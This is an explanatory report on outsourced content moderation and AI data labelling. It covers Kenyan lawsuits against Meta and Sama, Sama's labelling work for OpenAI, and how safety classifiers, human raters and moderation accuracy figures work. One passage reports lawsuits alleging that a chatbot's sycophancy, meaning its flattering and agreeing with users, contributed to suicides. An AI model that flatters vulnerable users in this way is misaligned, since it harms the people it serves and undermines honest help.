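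Nderi had already blocked the redundancies in March, on the day the moderators filed. While that order was in force, Mutemi told the court that Sama had stopped paying her clients. Sama replied that it was still paying those whose contracts had not expired, according to Muthoni. Ongaya's orders also affected people outside the case. Majorel had hired and trained its own moderators, and its lawyer later said it dismissed more than 200 staff in December 2023 because the orders kept it from starting work.

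In August 2023 Meta agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former Chief Justice of Kenya. The parties had 21 days to settle, but the talks collapsed that October. Mutemi accused the companies of "buying time" by repeatedly asking for extensions and then refusing to take responsibility. Mediation is confidential, so outsiders can't check the accusation. The moderators asked the court to hold Meta in contempt for disobeying the orders, but the court refused in December, as DW's *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* reported.

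The three judges who dismissed Meta's jurisdiction appeals gave a second judgment the same day, Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). It set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety", including the finding on who the employer was and all the orders. Most coverage focused on Meta's defeat, although Muthoni and The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reported both decisions. Nothias's overview, based on a March 2026 talk, still recounts the "true employer" finding without mentioning that the Court of Appeal overturned it.

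The appeal judges held that Ongaya had in effect written a final judgment before anyone had cross-examined a witness, when he only had to decide whether the moderators needed temporary protection. For example, he had ordered psychiatric care, although the companies said that only one moderator had produced a medical report, for insomnia. The moderators filed much fuller psychiatric evidence, from Kenyatta National Hospital, less than three months after the appeal judgment. The judges did not decide that Sama was the only employer.

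Meta and the moderators thus lost for much the same reason, because each had asked a judge to settle disputed facts before trial. Meta only had to keep defending the cases, while the moderators lost all the temporary protection they had won.

Nderi was due to rule in both employment cases on 12 February 2026. The court postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to Capital News' *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026), and the moderators considered asking the Chief Justice to intervene. The dispute was continuing in mid-November, when Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, wrote about who is accountable for the harm that moderators say the work did to them. By then, Motaung had been waiting four and a half years. Meta's appeals account for part of that time, but the court itself was responsible for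 the February postponement.

Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings. That is 120 million each, more than twice the fixed damages in the older case.

### The American settlement

Facebook moderators in the United States got a result much sooner. Selena Scola, who had worked for a contractor in California, sued Facebook there in September 2018 over the trauma of watching violent and abusive posts. Twenty months later, in May 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million. Motaung needed the same amount of time to get permission to serve his papers.

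The American moderators also worked for contractors, so outsourcing alone doesn't explain the difference. Facebook has its headquarters in California, so nobody could argue that it was absent from the state. Because it settled, without admitting wrongdoing, no American court decided whether a platform owes a duty of care to its contractors' moderators.

The settlement covered more than 11,000 people. Each was to get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could get up to $50,000. The average was under $5,000 before legal fees.

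Settling with the 183 moderators in Kenya at the same average would cost Meta less than $1 million, and paying all of them the American maximum would cost about $9 million. The moderators want about $350,000 each in fixed damages, so they might well refuse either offer. But both sums are small for Meta, which suggests it is more worried about the precedent. A finding that it employs its contractors' staff, or is responsible for them wherever they work, could affect its moderation sites around the world.

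### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in northern Ethiopia. In October 2021 a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was at war with the federal government. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, writes that users called him a "snake" and a threat to the Amhara community, and that some complained the posts were only warning him and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead. His home address had been published before the killing, according to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025).

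His son, Abrham Meareg, says he reported posts to Facebook before the killing and that the company acted on one of them only afterwards. The other Ethiopian claimant, Fisseha Tekle, was a researcher for Amnesty International. He received death threats on Facebook after writing a report on violence by all sides in the war.

They allege that Meta's algorithm recommended hateful and inciting posts to users, and that the company's moderators were too few and too slow to remove them. They also allege that Meta discriminated against users in Africa by treating users in some other countries better. They want the court to make Meta hire enough moderators with the right languages and cultural knowledge, and to make it stop hateful posts from going viral.

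Ethiopia has more than 80 languages. Facebook moderated some of them from Nairobi, where one of the moderators in the dismissal case handled posts in Amharic and Tigrinya from 2021. Meta has said that it employs people with local knowledge and has worked on detecting violations in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. The trial court will therefore have to consider whether Meta had enough people for the main languages during a war.

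Meta at first supported the claimants' request for a bench of several judges, then changed law firms and withdrew its support in November 2023. Meta had meanwhile applied to have the case dismissed. The High Court refused on 3 April 2025 (Kenya Law, *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*, 2025). The claims involved fundamental rights, and the court would not dismiss them on the basis of disputed facts, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025).

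The High Court also decided that the legal questions were new and difficult enough to need at least three judges. Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025) reported that the court asked the Chief Justice to appoint them and that Meta asked for permission to appeal. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, 19 months after the decision.

At trial, the claimants will have to connect Facebook to the killing. The timing and the calls for action are strong evidence that the posts put Professor Meareg in danger. But his killers may have known who he was without Facebook, as colleagues and neighbours presumably did. The judges would need some reason to think that the posts prompted the attack or made it more likely.

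### Why the claimants did not sue in California

The obvious place to sue Meta is California, where it can't deny being present and has the money to pay. The plaintiffs probably avoided California because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Deciding whether to remove a post is part of publishing, so a claim that Facebook should have taken down the posts about Professor Meareg would probably fail without the court examining how well Facebook had moderated them.

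The claim about the algorithm is less clear. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook when its software recommended posts by Hamas. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations to a child were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. Neither decision binds courts in California. Claimants there also face a 2023 US Supreme Court ruling that Twitter had not aided a terrorist group's attack merely by hosting the group's supporters and failing to remove them.

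Without Section 230, companies would risk a lawsuit over every post and would probably remove anything doubtful, including accurate reports of atrocities. The law also lets them moderate without becoming liable for whatever they miss. But because of it, people like Abrham Meareg can't get an American court to examine whether Meta's precautions were reasonable. Scola did not have this problem, since a moderator's claim about an unsafe job doesn't treat Facebook as a publisher.

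The Ethiopian claimants gave the High Court several reasons to hear the case in Nairobi. Facebook recommends inciting posts to people in Kenya and sells advertising there, and Tekle lives there. Their main argument is that any failure to protect Ethiopians took place partly in Kenya, because Meta based its moderation for much of eastern and southern Africa in Nairobi.

Sending moderation work abroad may have helped the claimants in this case, although it usually makes a company harder to hold to account. If Meta's own staff in California had done the moderation, the claimants would have had a much weaker argument for suing in Kenya. Meta can reply that the killing happened in Ethiopia, that the posts came from Facebook users and that a Kenyan court should not decide the case. By its own account, the case rests on an unprecedented legal theory.

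### A reviewer's mistake or a staffing decision

Suppose a moderator in Nairobi opened a post about Professor Meareg, took "snake" for an ordinary insult and left it up. That would be a reviewer's mistake. If the post instead waited three weeks because the company had paid for too few moderators who could read Amharic, the delay would be the result of a staffing decision rather than a reviewer's mistake. Both can contribute to the same error, as when a moderator misreads a post because the time limit is too short to look up an unfamiliar word.

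To hold Meta liable for a moderator's mistake, the claimants would have to show that it answers for the work of Sama's staff. One of the organisations in the case has asked the High Court whether a platform is liable when it outsources its moderation. A decision to employ too few Amharic speakers, by contrast, would be Meta's own. In the dismissal case, a moderator swore that Meta controlled the number of moderators as well as the rules and the software. If that is true, Meta can't shift responsibility for understaffing to Sama.

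Meta's records should show which explanation is right. SRT logged moderators' work closely enough to calculate their pay, so it presumably recorded whether anyone opened a given post, when, and what they decided. Meta should also know how long reported posts waited in each language. If Amharic reports waited days and English ones an hour, that would support both the staffing and discrimination claims. If the waits were similar and moderators had looked at the posts, the claimants would have to rely more on moderators' mistakes or on the algorithm.

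The claimants do not need to identify an individual moderator, since most of their allegations concern Meta's own policies. This narrows the accountability gap but leaves the difficult question of how much moderation is enough. A company can't read every post, and during a war the number of reports can rise faster than it can hire and train people. Meta could fairly argue that some dangerous posts will get through any system. The judges would need a standard for reasonable effort, such as how quickly Meta added Amharic and Tigrinya speakers after the war began, and whether it did as much in other countries with similar risks.

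### Collecting the money

Claimants who win in Nairobi may still have trouble getting paid. If Meta did not pay voluntarily, they would look first for assets in Kenya, such as money that Kenyan advertisers owe the company. Meta says it has no presence there, and many advertisers probably pay a company abroad directly by card. The moderators could also pursue Sama, but 9.3 billion shillings may be far more than a contractor could pay.

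They would then have to take the judgment to California or Ireland. California's courts generally enforce foreign judgments for money, but they can refuse if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant, if its procedures were unfair or if the judgment conflicts with public policy. Meta therefore has good reason to keep objecting to jurisdiction, even after losing on that issue in Kenya. In 2023 it filed a sworn statement in the dismissal case "under protest of the Court's jurisdiction", wording that could help it argue later that it never accepted the court's authority.

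A California court would be more likely to enforce an award to the moderators than one in the Ethiopian case, because the moderators' award would resemble one for an ordinary workplace injury. Meta could argue that an award in the Ethiopian case punishes conduct that Section 230 protects. An order to hire more moderators or change an algorithm would be even harder to enforce, since the rules on foreign judgments mainly cover awards of money.

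### The bill to protect outsourcing clients

The Kenyan government wants more outsourcing work, and these lawsuits could discourage foreign clients from sending it. Gathimba writes that the government has effectively taken Meta's side. In the 2024 appeals, counsel for the Attorney General and three ministries did support the companies against Ongaya's orders, arguing that moderators whose contracts had expired should not go on being paid. But they took no position on whether Meta could be sued.

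A bill in the Senate would go further and make the outsourcing firm answer for workers' claims instead of its foreign client. In December 2024 President William Ruto told a public meeting that the government had already changed the law so that nobody could take outsourcing firms to court again, but that seems to have been premature. Parliament passed a law on business that month, but it dealt with banking and other matters. The bill and that law have similar names, which may explain why GIZ's reports disagree about whether the bill's protection for foreign clients is in force. It was probably still a proposal when GIZ published the reports in 2026.

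There is a fair case for the bill. Kenya competes with India and the Philippines for this work, and clients are more likely to choose a country where they know which company carries the risk. Young people who might get those jobs also have an interest in the outcome. But the bill would put the risk on a contractor that may not be able to pay compensation and, if Ongaya was right about the software, doesn't control the pace or content of the work. A fairer version could protect only clients that leave those decisions to the contractor, or require clients to guarantee compensation.

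Even if the bill passed, it might not end the existing cases. New laws do not usually cancel claims about earlier events unless they clearly provide for it, and the moderators rely partly on the constitution, which overrides ordinary legislation. The bill poses even less risk to the Ethiopian claimants, because the protection GIZ describes concerns contractors' working conditions, not harm to the public.

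## Safety labels for OpenAI and the contractors behind today's chatbots

The moderators in Nairobi judged posts that people had already published. From November 2021, a smaller group at Sama read and labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so that software could learn to recognise it. The group annotated data rather than overseeing the chatbot, and OpenAI used the labels in building a filter that checks the chatbot's answers before users see them.

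### Sama's work for OpenAI

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, which handled material about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The main account is Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), which draws on interviews with four of the workers, as well as payslips and internal documents from both companies.

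OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, including a bonus of about $70 a month for reading explicit material. The quality analysts who checked their labels could earn up to $2. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama said pay ranged from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid the most. It also said the $12.50 had to cover its premises, benefits, analysts and team leaders. Even at $1.44 an hour, a junior labeller's pay left about $11 of the hourly fee for tax, overheads and profit.

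The two sides also disagree about the pace. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker labeling 250 a shift has just over two minutes for each, which isn't enough to read 1,000 words carefully, while a worker labeling 70 has nearly eight.

A rough calculation favours Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift. OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours, or some 1,300 shifts. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages. At 70 a shift, the teams would have labelled about 93,000, compared with 200,000 at 150 a shift. The calculation isn't conclusive, because several people may have labelled the same passage and some of the paid hours may have been spent on training.

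All four workers told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

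The contracts ended eight months early, after a separate pilot project in which Sama collected violent and sexual images for OpenAI. The pilot began in February 2022, and Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images for $787.50. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began, and that Sama cancelled all the work once its East African team objected. Sama also dismissed the people who had accepted the request without proper vetting. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication and said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

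According to four Sama employees, managers gave workers a different reason, blaming Time's 14 February article about the company's Facebook moderators. Three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down its work for OpenAI. The images and the publicity may both have contributed. Most of the labellers moved to jobs without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that "it was a way to provide for our families".

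### From a label to a filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, describes how the company builds such filters. Sama's labels may not have gone into the model it presents, but the basic steps are common to most filters of this kind.

OpenAI started with a list of five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some had levels of severity. For example, a neutral mention of someone's religion was acceptable, a derogatory stereotype counted as hateful, and a call for violence against believers fell into the most severe level. Annotators outside OpenAI then followed written instructions to sort passages into these categories.

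The classifier trained on the sorted examples was a small language model that gave a passage a score between 0 and 1 for each category. During training, software compares the scores with the annotators' labels and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference, repeating this across all the examples. The finished classifier can score text that no annotator has seen.

Someone at the company chooses the threshold score at which the filter blocks an answer. The labellers have no say in this choice, which affects which errors the filter makes more often. Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT how to help a friend who self-harms, and the classifier scores the draft answer at 0.6 for self-harm. A threshold of 0.5 would block this useful advice, while a threshold of 0.7 would let it through along with some answers that encourage self-harm.

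The labels are hard to check because harmful text is rare. About 97 per cent of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic was safe, so an annotator who marked everything "safe" without reading it would agree with a careful auditor about 97 per cent of the time. The accuracy targets of 98 or 99 per cent that workers described to GIZ could therefore be almost meaningless for a job like this.

Markov and colleagues used a stricter measure, the F-1 score. It combines precision (P), the share of passages labelled harmful that really are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful passages that the annotators caught:

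F-1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An annotator who marks every passage "safe" catches no harmful ones and scores zero. For each category, OpenAI's auditors checked ten passages that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model rated as probably harmful. They could then retrain annotators in the categories that caused problems.

### One wrong label

In March 2022 a Sama worker was reading a story in which a character is raped but later appears to consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply from them.

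Suppose she guessed and marked the story as consensual. Unless a quality analyst corrected her, the label would have gone to OpenAI with tens of thousands of others. Training on it would have made the classifier slightly more likely to treat such stories as harmless, while other workers' labels on similar passages would have had the opposite effect. Months later, the classifier might have scored a similar scene at 0.52 instead of 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have blocked the scene either way.

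If the filter let through a scene it should have blocked, Sama's records might show who labelled each passage, but it would be very hard to show that any one label caused the failure. To test one label, OpenAI would have to retrain the classifier without it and compare the results, then repeat this for every other label that might have contributed. The threshold and the choice of examples would also have contributed to the failure. In Austin, by contrast, investigators could match a single logged answer to a single car.

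A flaw in the instructions would do far more damage. If OpenAI had told the team that later consent made such a story harmless, everyone would have labelled it harmless. Sama's analysts, applying the same rule, would have approved the labels, and the classifier would have learned the rule as a reliable pattern.

OpenAI's own check for bad labels would probably also have missed a mistaken labelling rule. Its researchers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They looked for passages where the score and the label disagreed, and if more than 30 per cent of a sample of these turned out to be mislabelled, annotators relabelled all of them. This method is good at finding isolated slips, but a mistaken rule would affect both halves, so the models' scores would match the wrong labels.

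A single labelling error matters more in a rare category. Self-harm made up 0.09 per cent of the passages that OpenAI drew at random, or about five in 6,000, so one wrong label could spoil a fifth of the self-harm examples. OpenAI reduced this risk by having the model select passages that were probably harmful or hard to classify, which raised the share of self-harm passages about twentyfold.

A filter can also make errors even when every label is correct. OpenAI's classifier could rate the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. The client company's staff are therefore mainly responsible for a filter's errors, because they write the instructions, choose the examples and set the threshold.

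### Who rates chatbots now

Besides labels for filters, laboratories now pay people to compare or score a chatbot's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind that scored well. They also pay for red-teaming, in which people try to provoke the model into doing something harmful so that the company can fix the weakness.

Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real users' conversations with ChatGPT. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several possible answers. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter and agree with users. Lawsuits allege that an earlier model's sycophancy contributed to several suicides. If raters reward flattery, or are not warned about it in their instructions, the next model may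 flatter users more.

One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first uses software to remove personal details, but it acknowledges that some get through. Under the instructions, raters must escalate anything that raises a safety concern, so a rater could be the first person to notice a user is in danger. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to Cox that it uses human review too.

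More of the work now goes to specialists. Software can test whether a computer program runs, but no such test exists for a good financial analysis or advertisement. Laboratories therefore pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mercor, one of the platforms that supply these professionals, started by matching technology companies with engineers abroad. The company says about 30,000 professionals now work through it each week, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients. Such specialists can earn $150 an hour or more, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

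Better pay has not brought much security. 凤凰网 follows Katya, a pseudonymous writer who lost marketing work to AI and then joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and criteria for judging other answers. Managers called the laboratory only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later said it was cancelled. In her next job she rated a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English.

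Written criteria also make it easier to use AI raters, since a model can apply the same list to thousands of answers. Since 2022, Anthropic has used a model's judgments, guided by a written set of principles, in place of people's for part of its safety training. Models can also do the kind of labelling that Sama's workers did, and *CoPE* (2025) presents a small one built for it. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much human rating AI has replaced.

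Chatbots also replace some human judgment unofficially. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes Brazilians who checked facts in posts and advertisements for Meta through the platform Appen. They had to get through 40 items an hour, for $3.50. Under pressure and without adequate guidelines, they often asked ChatGPT to help classify the posts, so Meta sometimes got a chatbot's judgment when it was paying for a person's.

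AI raters also increase the effect of one person's mistake. A single wrong label has little effect when many people label passages, but if a specialist makes an error in the criteria that an AI rater applies to thousands of answers, it affects all of them, much as a bad instruction to Sama's team would have. Such an error is easier to find and trace, however, because the criteria are in ordinary language and the platform should know who wrote them.

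People are still most useful where there is no settled answer for a model to copy. They write the criteria, decide disputed cases, judge the tone of real conversations and think of attacks nobody has tried. Low-paid work also continues. Koebler (2026) reported in March, in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that underpaid Kenyans were still doing work behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots.

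### SOMO's map of the suppliers

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 suppliers of data work between them, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published for SOMO in March 2026. Amazon had 18, and Google and Microsoft had 15 each. Twenty of the 30 suppliers have their headquarters in the United States, although many of them recruit worldwide. Silva used only public sources, so the list is probably incomplete, and it doesn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

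Silva also reports that one client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue, while clients spread their work across many suppliers. Google provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it announced the end of their contract in 2024. Appen then cut costs by $13.5 million and shed at least 100 direct employees.

A year earlier, American workers on the Google project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it ended the contract for efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. The raise may have influenced the decision, but the timing doesn't prove it. Changing suppliers can affect quality, because raters who have learned a client's rules may lose their jobs when the contract ends.

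One platform that Google used required workers to give up the right to take collective legal action. Amazon's cloud business screens labelling firms for security and checks whether their employees sign secrecy agreements before recommending the firms to customers, but Silva found no indication that it screens them for working conditions. Fairwork had assessed only four of the 30 suppliers, and all four scored below 5 out of 10.

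Amazon told SOMO that its supply chain standards apply to all its suppliers and require safe conditions and respect for workers. Appen said it had introduced new rates so that everyone earns at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI also said its workers' earnings meet local minimum wages, and argued that Fairwork's assessment was too subjective. It stressed that people on its Remotasks platform choose when and how much they work.

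### What the laboratories disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scores 13 AI developers on how much they publish about their models. One of its 100 indicators covers how companies pay data workers, where those workers are and what protections they have. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though the researchers had also replaced many indicators and made others stricter.

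Twelve indicators cover how a company acquires its data. OpenAI met one of them, Anthropic three, and Google and Meta four each. Only three of the twelve concern data that people produce specifically for a model: where it comes from, what instructions the workers get, and their pay, location and protections. OpenAI must therefore have missed at least two of these. The totals don't show how the other companies did on these three, since a company could earn its points on other indicators, such as describing its web crawler.

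IBM met all twelve, which shows that a developer can publish this information, although IBM sells mainly to businesses that may insist on it. The index measures disclosure, so a high score isn't evidence of good pay. A company can even earn a point by saying it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it.

Laboratories are sometimes more open about outside experts than about the firms that supply their annotation labor. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic name the outside parties they hire to evaluate their models' risks, while Google and Meta do not. But OpenAI did not name its outsourcing firms when Perrigo investigated Sama, and in 2025 Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used, according to Silva.

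The companies publish or describe some standards. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, a document about the model's testing and safety, Anthropic wrote that it hires people through data work platforms to compare answers and do safety evaluations and adversarial testing. It said it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe practices, wherever the workers are. Google has guidelines on the ethical sourcing of data work. Meta told Perrigo that it requires its contractors to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". OpenAI's reply about Sama shows the limits of such standards, because the company's understanding of the safeguards differed from the workers' accounts.

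A company that discloses nothing about its raters may still treat them well, and it can have good reasons for not naming a supplier. In June 2025 Meta announced it was buying 49 per cent of Scale AI. Google, which reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale's revenue, quickly cut ties, apparently because it feared Meta would learn about its plans and data. A laboratory with that concern could still, without revealing much to competitors, publish the countries where its raters work and their lowest hourly pay.

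## How accurate outsourced labels and moderation decisions are

Companies mostly use four methods to measure how accurate their labellers and moderators are.

The cheapest way to measure a worker's accuracy is to hide test items in their ordinary queue. The company settles the right answers in advance and counts how many the worker matches. Everyone gets the same test, but the items tend to be clear cases, because staff had to agree on the answers, and experienced workers may learn to recognise them.

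A senior colleague can recheck a sample of finished work, as Sama's analysts did in Nairobi. This review includes hard cases, but it fails to catch errors when both people lack the same knowledge. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) quotes a moderator in Kenya who struggled with posts from Tanzania. The quality analyst, also Kenyan, would tell the moderator to make a decision and discuss it later in training. The word "shoga" can mean a friend in Tanzania but more likely means a gay person in Kenya. If both read it the Kenyan way, the moderator might remove a friendly greeting and the analyst would mark the decision correct.

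Platforms also count how often they reverse a decision after a user appeals. People who appeal have a stake in the outcome and may know things the reviewer didn't. But most people never appeal, and a harmful post that nobody reports doesn't appear in the figures.

A company can measure inter-annotator agreement without knowing the correct answers. Two or more people judge the same items independently, and the company counts how often their answers match.

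### A worked example

Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 1,000 posts.

| | Reviewer B removes | Reviewer B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A removes | 30 | 20 |
| Reviewer A keeps | 20 | 930 |

They agree on 960 posts, or 96 per cent. Much of that agreement would happen anyway, because nearly all the posts are harmless. Each reviewer removes 5 per cent and keeps 95 per cent. If they chose their posts at random, they would both remove 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05) and both keep 90.25 per cent (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree 90.5 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, is

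kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here gives (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Between them, these two removed 70 posts and agreed on only 30 of those.

Now suppose B is an expert who is always right, and A's employer has promised the client 95 per cent accuracy. A misses 20 of the 50 posts that broke the rules and removes 20 that didn't, but still meets the target with 96 per cent. As with the labels for OpenAI, a reviewer who approved all 1,000 posts without reading them would also meet the target, with exactly 95 per cent.

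The score depends on the mix of posts. If half of 100 test items broke the rules, A would catch about 30 of those 50 and correctly keep about 49 of the others, for a score of 79 per cent. A contract target therefore means little unless the contract also specifies which posts count towards it. Separate targets for missed violations and wrongful removals would be better still.

Kappa has weaknesses too. Two reviewers who apply the same mistaken rule will have a high kappa, and a low kappa may come from vague instructions or a question that reasonable people disagree on. Kappa also tends to fall as violations get rarer, even if the reviewers are just as careful.

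### What the platforms report in Europe

European law requires large platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use a common format, which eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Some of the figures show that software can score high on accuracy while missing many violations. YouTube reported 98.9 per cent accuracy for users' posts but a recall of 0.15 per cent, which on the usual definition means its software caught three in every 2,000 violations. Facebook reported perfect accuracy, to four decimal places, and a recall of 52 per cent.

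Some of the figures are inconsistent. Snapchat reported precision of 94 per cent, recall of 95 per cent and accuracy of 84 per cent. With that precision and recall, accuracy on the same set of posts can't be lower than about 90 per cent, so Snapchat must have combined different samples or averages, or made a mistake. TikTok reported 91.8 per cent accuracy in the common format, but TikTok (2025) had announced 99.2 per cent for its "moderation systems" for the first half of 2025. The gap probably comes from different definitions, since accuracy is unlikely to have fallen so suddenly.

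None of this measures human reviewers. Outsiders can't calculate a separate figure for them from the EU's public database of moderation decisions either, because platforms don't reliably record whether a person or software made each decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. X marked almost every decision as manual but reported making practically all of them on the day the post appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

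Reversals on appeal are a closer measure of human accuracy, because they include decisions that people made. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures in the law's first two years, and that the platforms overturned about 30 per cent. That rate can't be applied to all moderation decisions, because people who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal.

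Meta (2025) reports that Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items of ordinary user content in the EU from January to June 2025. It received 2.25 million appeals and restored 786,000 items, equal to 35 per cent of appeals but only 3.3 per cent of removals. Neither percentage is the error rate, because fewer than one removal in ten led to an appeal and many mistakes may have gone uncorrected. Meta also cautions that it restores some posts for reasons other than errors, and some appeals concerned removals from earlier periods.

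Meta's counts can be used to compare software with people, at least roughly:

| Reason for removal | Removed by automation | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% |
| Adult sexual solicitation and explicit language | 78% | 58% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 71% | 41% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
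| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |

Apart from spam, appeals succeeded much less often in the categories where people made more of the decisions. This may be because Meta's reviewers, most of whom work for contractors, are more accurate than its software at these tasks. But the categories may also differ in how often appeals correct mistakes. An obvious software error is easy to reverse, while a person rechecking a threat may follow the same instructions as the first reviewer and make the same mistake.

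Platforms also make the opposite error of leaving up posts they should remove. When Facebook refused to remove posts that people had reported, they appealed 1.94 million times, and Facebook then removed 190,000 posts, or about 10 per cent. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that users brought to this outside body about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Euronews (2026) reported that the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70 per cent. Those users had persisted after the platform refused them, so their cases were probably stronger than average. Even so, the gap is a reason to be wary of error rates that a company calculates by checking its own work.

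Users who win their case before an outside dispute body may still not get the result they wanted. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 491 decisions from these bodies, 295 of them against it. Meta says it implemented the decision in 32 per cent of disputes.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats the company's claim that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram worldwide in a quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1 per cent would be 200 million mistakes. The total also includes posts that nobody had a reason to review, so even very inaccurate moderators would barely raise the percentage.

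The European figures don't show who reviewed the posts, and the closest proxy they offer is language. Meta reports how often it later restored Facebook posts that its software had removed. The rate was 5.9 per cent for Slovenian, 10.7 per cent for English, 20.6 per cent for Spanish and 24.7 per cent for Maltese. A lack of reviewers doesn't fully explain the high rates. Maltese had one reviewer, but Spanish had 3,045, and Irish had none with a rate of only 6.3 per cent. A language without reviewers might even have a lower rate, because nobody is there to recognise the mistakes.

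Meta lists its reviewers by language, not by country or employer. It audits random samples of their decisions. The results would give a far better estimate of accuracy than appeals do, but the report doesn't include them.

### Moderating in the wrong dialect

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, studied moderation in four languages for which little training data exists. It surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, platform staff and campaigners. The interviews explain how errors happen, but the studies didn't recheck a sample of posts, so they can't show how common errors are.

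For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024), Elswah interviewed 14 people, including six current or former moderators and six people with experience inside the platforms. She also held five focus groups and surveyed 111 users. Moderators working for contractors in North Africa received posts from anywhere in the Arab world, so a Tunisian moderator might be judging slang from the Gulf. Meanings differ even between neighboring countries. The word "qar'a" means a bottle of water in Algeria but a pumpkin in Tunisia. One moderator blamed most mistakes on not understanding the language.

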